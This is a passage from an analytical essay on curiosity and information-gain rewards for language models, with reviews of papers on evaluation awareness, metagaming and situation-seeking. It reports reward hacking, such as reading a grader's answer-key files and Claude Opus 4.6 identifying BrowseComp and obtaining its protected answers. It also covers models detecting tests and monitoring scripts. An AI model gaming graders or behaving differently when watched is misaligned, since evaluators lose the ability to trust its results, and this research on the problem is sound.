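The answer key also limits which facts can earn a reward. Suppose a model is looking up the capital of a country and could open a record that shows whether it is in a test or in deployment. Reading the record doesn't raise the probability the model assigns to the correct capital, so it earns nothing. After normalisation, it may lower the total reward, as any turn that earns nothing does. Answer-conditioned gain is therefore a poor way to teach a model general curiosity about its situation.

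The reward can still encourage a model to find out how it is scored. Reading a file that contains the answer key would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to almost 1, a gain of 2.30 nats, which is more than the two legitimate searches produced together. In an ambiguous case like the *Childhood* question, a model that considers two authors equally likely would gain 0.69 nats by finding out which one the key accepts, and no fact about the books could settle that. Wang and colleagues argue that their reward resists reward hacking because training on it alone didn't collapse. But their experiments tested ordinary web searches, so they are weak evidence about an environment where the agent can reach the grader's files.

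No one can compute this reward for a question whose answer is unknown. A deployed model could keep habits it learned from the reward during training, but it couldn't use the reward itself to plan.

### Learning about the user

When a request is vague, the person who made it often has the missing information. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan et al., 2025) trains a conversational agent with an added reward for improving its model of the user. This is closer to the curiosity rewards for simulated agents, because the agent is rewarded for what it learns about the user separately from how well it completes a task.

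Such a reward could lead the agent to investigate its own situation by learning about the person it is talking to. If the user model only distinguishes beginners from experts, the agent has no reason to ask about anything else. But if the model also distinguishes customers from safety testers, the agent would earn more reward by finding out which one it is talking to, and would therefore learn whether it is being tested.

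In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) rewarded questions that recover specific missing facts. They found that over half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, yet the models they tested asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of such cases. To build training data, they listed the user's goals and details in complete requests, then removed some of those goals and details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became a request to "work on" the article.

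A stronger model, which can see the missing facts, proposes several questions at each point in the conversation. A simulated user answers, and each question earns

reward = Q + α min(n, n_max)

where n is the number of facts it newly recovered, n_max is a cap, α is a weight, and Q estimates how good the final answer will be if the conversation continues from there. The model in training never sees the hidden facts. It learns to prefer questions that earned more than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained model elicited missing information for more than 88% of vague requests without asking too much when requests were complete. This suggests that it learned to notice when something was missing, and not just to ask questions every time.

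The reward counts facts instead of bits, so confirming something nearly certain earns as much as settling an open question. It also covers only the facts the annotators listed, so a question about who monitors the conversation would earn nothing unless the answer was on the list or improved the final response. The model might still learn to ask about missing information on other subjects, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test for questions about the model's own situation.

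### Paying for whatever changes the next action

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for seeking feedback that influences its next action, which requires neither an answer key nor a list of facts. After the agent asks a question or uses a tool, it receives feedback and takes its next action. The program calculates the probability of that action given the feedback, then calculates it again with the feedback replaced by a placeholder indicating that no information was found. The reward is the difference between the two log probabilities, averaged over the action's tokens, so the agent earns nothing for feedback it ignores.

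Kong and colleagues prove that this reward corresponds, on average, to the mutual information between the feedback and the next action. Their theorem compares the action's probability with its average over all the feedback the agent might have received, but the training program compares it with the action's probability given the placeholder. Ignoring the averaging over tokens, using the placeholder adds a KL divergence, which is never negative. Completely predictable feedback can therefore earn a reward if the agent would have acted differently when told there was no information.

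They also prove that an agent can't succeed without enough information. If the user has one of M equally likely intentions and the agent must identify it with an error rate of at most δ, the total information must be at least

ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy, in nats, of an event with probability δ. With eight possible intentions and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 1.56 nats. The converse doesn't hold, since an agent can collect plenty of information and still fail.

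To keep the agent on task, the program gives the information reward less weight when outcomes differ widely within a group of rollouts. Kong and colleagues report results 14% to 16% better than GRPO-based methods on tasks that include clarifying requests, writing code with a user and using tools. They also found that high rewards went mostly to steps relevant to the task.

An agent could earn this reward directly by learning about its own situation. Suppose it would take one action in a test and another in deployment. If it opens the record and sees which one it is in, that determines its action. The record therefore carries up to 1 bit of mutual information with the action, whether or not the difference improves the outcome. An agent that acts the same way in both cases gets no reward for learning which one it is in. The reward therefore wouldn't make an agent start treating tests differently,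 but if the agent already did, training could strengthen its habit of checking.

The weighting doesn't remove this incentive, because the information reward counts most when all rollouts in a group have similar outcomes, whether they all fail or all succeed. Once an agent has mastered a task, the outcome advantages vanish and the information reward becomes the main signal. The record experiment is hypothetical, since Kong and colleagues studied how agents learn about users and tasks.

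### Rewarding certainty

Another method that needs no answer key rewards a model for becoming more certain of its own answer. For an ideal Bayesian agent, the expected fall in entropy equals the expected information gain. The two rewards can differ for a language model, because it can change its stated or internal probabilities without learning anything.

Suppose a model gives two answers equal probability and then, without consulting any source, raises one to 99%. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.081 bits, so a certainty reward would be 0.919 bits whether or not the favoured answer is correct. If that answer is wrong, answer-conditioned gain would be log₂(0.01/0.5), or −5.64 bits.

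Rewarding certainty strengthens a model's most probable answer. This can still help when that answer is usually right, but it reinforces errors when the answer is usually wrong. The reward does not distinguish between the two cases, so developers need known answers or some other outside check to tell them apart.

If a model were rewarded for information gain about whether it was in a test, it could earn the reward by opening the record or by assuming an answer. Assuming an answer takes no search and works even when the model can't open the record. A model trained this way might become very confident that it was in a test, or that it wasn't, without learning to investigate.

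## Do current models seek information about their own situation?

As far as developers have disclosed, nobody trained today's leading language models to gain information for its own sake. If these models look for facts about their situation, it is probably because they learned from other training that such facts are useful. Evidence from these models is therefore mainly about seeking information as a means to other goals, and is a poor guide to what a reward for information gain would add.

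A model can also pick up information about its situation without looking for it, for example when a prompt reads like an exam question. In the earlier example of a record that shows whether an episode is a test, such a model can infer the answer without opening the record. Researchers have measured this kind of noticing much more often than they have measured whether models look for the information.

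### Paying to read a safety report

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) describes a benchmark called SAFE that offers models optional information and varies how much it is worth. The model plays a professional, such as a clinical director, who is about to launch an AI system. It can inspect a safety report first or launch immediately. If it inspects the report, it then decides whether to halt, launch, or launch with a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and halting earns nothing.

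The 900 scenarios combine five fields of work, three probabilities that the report contains a problem, four levels of severity, five consequences of inspecting the report and three ways of presenting the evidence. Four of the consequences are deductions of 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. In the fifth case, asking for the report triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project. Each model faced every scenario five times. The table shows how often the models inspected when the prompt offered them a named report.

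| Model | Overall | Negligible problems | High-severity problems | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |

Inspection also fell as the numerical cost rose, though Opus 4.8 stayed close to 100%.

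The payoffs are enough to work out roughly what an ideal reward maximiser would do. Let p be the stated probability of a problem, and f the probability that a problem of the given severity makes the launch fail. Assume that a launch without a problem always succeeds. Launching despite a known problem then brings 100 − 250f points on average, so halting is better once f exceeds 0.4. Before subtracting its cost, inspection is worth

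VOI = p × max(0, 250f − 100)

The information gain from learning whether there is a problem depends only on p.

| Chance of a problem | VOI if 25% of problems cause failure | VOI if 50% do | VOI if all do | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 2.5 | 15 | 0.469 |
| 40% | 0 | 10 | 60 | 0.971 |
| 70% | 0 | 17.5 | 105 | 0.881 |

The strong effect of severity fits value of information much better than information gain, because severity should make no difference to an agent that is only trying to find out whether there is a problem. Most of the increase came between low and medium severity, which is also where Tafveez's scoring switches from expecting a partial fix to expecting a halt.

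Probability had a much weaker effect, and Tafveez contrasts this with the models' explanations, nearly all of which weighed expected costs and benefits. But the formula also predicts a fairly weak effect. Suppose medium and high-severity problems always cause failure and milder ones never do. At a 10% chance of a medium or high-severity problem, inspection is worth 15 points, which covers two of the four numerical costs, and at 70% it covers all four. For milder problems, inspection isn't worth any of these costs. Averaged over all severities, the ideal agent would inspect only 25 percentage points more often at 70% than at 10%. If medium-severity problems caused failure half the time, the difference would be about 19 percentage points. The observed differences were 13, 14 and 21 percentage points for the three models whose inspection rates had room to change.

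This comparison is rough because the prompts never state f, but it means that a small average effect of probability is poor evidence that the models ignored probability. The model o3 inspected slightly less at 70% than at 40%, which resembles what information gain would predict. The other models didn't show this pattern, so it could easily be chance.

The results for negligible problems are harder to explain by payoffs. The prompt describes these problems as documentation errors that affect no users and need no fix before launch, so finding one shouldn't change the decision. Opus 4.8 still inspected 85% of the time, although inspecting was free at only one of the five cost levels. SAFE can't show whether the model values the information itself, distrusts the description, follows a general habit of caution, or suspects a safety test in which inspecting is the expected answer.

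A further experiment with 50 scenarios suggests that habits about proper procedure affect whether models inspect. All four models always inspected when doing so had no penalty or consequences. Deducting 60 points for inspecting reduced the rate to 18% for o3, 32% for Sonnet 4.6, 33% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Opus 4.8. Adding a duty to fix any problem, with possible cancellation, then raised the rate to 55% for GPT-5.5 and 96% for Opus 4.8, although a threat to the payoff should have lowered it. Tafveez suggests that the wording may have made inspection look like a procedure instead of a choice.

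The same duty had a more predictable effect on o3. When inspection was free, the duty and the threat of cancellation reduced o3's inspection rate from 100% to 40%, and removing the threat raised it to 86%. If a problem is minor, launching without inspecting earns 100 points, while finding the problem may lead to cancellation and earn nothing. Inspecting can therefore lower an agent's expected reward when somebody reacts to what it finds. The same could apply to reading a monitoring log if opening it alerted the monitor.

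The description of the evidence also affected whether models inspected it, at least in borderline cases. Tafveez selected 25 cases per model in which the model had skipped a search through vague background records. When the prompt instead described the evidence as a named report that might exist, the models inspected it in 48% to 80% of those cases. Neither value of information nor information gain explains such a large shift, although the two prompts also worded the probability and severity slightly differently.

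SAFE is good evidence that models will pay for information when the stakes are high. It is only indirect evidence that they seek information about their own situation, because the reports are about a product, not the model. The prompt also lists inspection as an option and states its cost, so, as Tafveez acknowledges, SAFE doesn't test whether a model would recognise by itself that something was missing.

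### What do tests of "curiosity" measure?

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured curiosity directly in 13 models. The paper defines curiosity as a drive to explore or seek information beyond the assigned task or authorised scope, and classes it as one of five misaligned motives. The other four are self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).

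The curiosity score is the average of the rates from two tests. The first measures how often the model asks for clarification when given 200 ambiguous requests. The second measures how often it chooses to explore unknown content in 150 multiple-choice questions, where it can explore only by accepting a safety-relevant downside.

Asking for clarification is doubtful evidence of a misaligned motive. Users who write vague requests usually benefit from being asked what they meant, and Zhang and colleagues, whose work was described earlier, trained a model to ask more often. The average also gives the same score, 0.25, to a model that asks about half of the ambiguous requests and never chooses costly exploration, and to a model that never asks and chooses costly exploration half the time. The second model is much more worrying.

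The second test comes closer to testing whether a model seeks information for its own sake, since the model gives something up to explore. But the model may explore because it expects the content to be useful. Its multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it has tools and a real task.

Huang and colleagues chart each model's curiosity score and describe these scores as generally lower than those for sycophancy and favouring AI, where many models scored around 0.5 or higher. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to reduce every motive on which it scored above 0.3. Curiosity wasn't among them, so the model's curiosity score before fine-tuning was at most 0.3.

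Their most striking result is a correlation of 0.84 between a combined risk score and how often models misbehaved undetected in simulated incidents. This is very weak evidence about curiosity, because the correlation could be just as high if curiosity didn't predict misbehavior at all. The combined score multiplies average scores for motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, and curiosity makes up only a fifth of the motive score. For a model with a motive score of 0.39, raising curiosity by 0.1 would increase the combined score by about 5%.

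The simulated incidents don't isolate curiosity either, even where Huang and colleagues give it as the motive. In one, an agent has to destroy a malware sample but secretly keeps a copy. But in the example they print, the agent's instructions told it to archive the dangerous part in a hidden folder first, so obedience explains the behaviour at least as well as curiosity does.

Their two tests of situational awareness more directly concern the model's own situation, and the models averaged 0.71 on them. In one, the model sees text or logs and must say whether it is most likely in pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. In the other, an agent has access to files, including one or more monitoring scripts, and must say whether there is a monitor and which file contains it. Both tests tell the model what to look for, so a high score shows that it can find the answer, but not that it would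 look unprompted.

### Noticing a test

Whether a model notices that it is being tested matters for safety, even if it never searches for information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Heidari and colleagues compared what six open-weight models wrote about being tested with what their internal activity indicated. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in each model's internal activity between the paired prompts and used the result as a probe, a direction along which they could score any other prompt. They tried the probe on real user conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark. At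 each model's best layer, the probe rated a random conversation as more like deployment than a random benchmark question over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models rarely mentioned the difference. Another language model read 3,000 answers from each model and looked for signs of awareness. It found signs in 0.17% to 6.1% of answers, depending on the model, but most were weak or ambiguous. No more than 0.2% of any model's answers showed explicit awareness or a strategic change in behaviour.

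The two measures also barely agreed on individual prompts. Their correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe. However, when Heidari and colleagues artificially shifted internal activity along the probe direction towards the evaluation side in four of the models, three gave answers that showed more signs of awareness, as predicted.

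The probe may partly detect style. Benchmark questions differ from casual conversations in topic and wording, so a model could represent "this looks like an exam question" without representing anything about who is watching. Choosing the best of many layers also makes the result look stronger than it is, since some layers performed worse than chance. A comparison with random directions makes it unlikely that the separation is due to luck alone, but differences in style could still explain it.

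Anthropic similarly reported that a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. The model's system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also reports an improvement over Opus 4.5 on a measure of how often the model mentions being evaluated. Counting mentions can therefore seriously underestimate how much a model has noticed.

### Does training increase it?

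Heidari and colleagues could follow two Olmo models through training because the models' developers published the intermediate versions. The share of answers with any sign of awareness rose in both models during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), from 0.9% after pretraining to 3.4% in the larger model and from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller one. Later stages raised the share only in the larger model, which reached 6.1% in its final reasoning version, while the smaller one ended at 3.2%.

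OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research have studied models during reinforcement learning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses **metagaming**, a broader category than awareness of tests. OpenAI defines it as a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it was given. This includes reasoning about whether a conversation is a test or what a grader will check.

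*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that explicit metagaming increased during a capabilities-focused part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. The post also describes a small environment in which hints about what would earn reward conflicted with direct instructions. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured the hints.

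This fits the prediction by Ngo and colleagues that training on outcomes favours situational awareness. It is weaker evidence that such training teaches a model to *look* for information, since a model can reason about a grader without opening any files. Training may also change what a model writes more than what it notices, as the weak agreement between Heidari and colleagues' two measures suggests. If reinforcement learning lengthens a model's reasoning, the model also has more chances to mention graders.

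The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. One of its examples comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of questions that test what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. A model that reasons about its circumstances in response to these questions may simply be answering them.

Even genuine metagaming doesn't show what a model's motive is. OpenAI acknowledges that it may be hard to tell whether a model reasons this way as an end or as a means to something else. Because a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) approach a related problem by giving models contrasting beliefs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

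### Looking for the test

The clearest case of a model investigating its situation involves Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model began with ordinary searches, then came to suspect that its question came from a test. It went through a list of known benchmarks, ruling one out after checking 122 of its questions, then identified BrowseComp and obtained the protected answers.

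After the model suspected it was in a test, it went looking for information about which one. It had several hypotheses and took actions that would distinguish between them. An agent rewarded for information gain about its situation would have a reason to do the same.

Value of information explains the case as well as curiosity does, because identifying the benchmark led the model to the answer it had been asked for. Answer-conditioned gain would reward the same search, as in the earlier example of a file containing the answer key. It would be better evidence of curiosity if a model went to similar trouble to identify a test when doing so couldn't help it answer.

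Shortcuts like these seem to have had little effect on the model's overall score. When Anthropic improved its method for detecting unintended solutions, it found three more in its best single-agent run and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found 11 in a version with several cooperating agents, which still answered eight of those questions correctly after Anthropic blocked the leaks. "Unintended solutions" is a broad category, so these numbers don't show how often the model tried to identify the test.

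Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI agents involved in a July incident seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how they were scored. How an agent is scored is information about its own situation in the strict sense, and because the agents acted to get it, this is stronger evidence than questionnaire answers. But understanding the scoring could help them get a passing score, so the finding doesn't show that they valued the information for its own sake.
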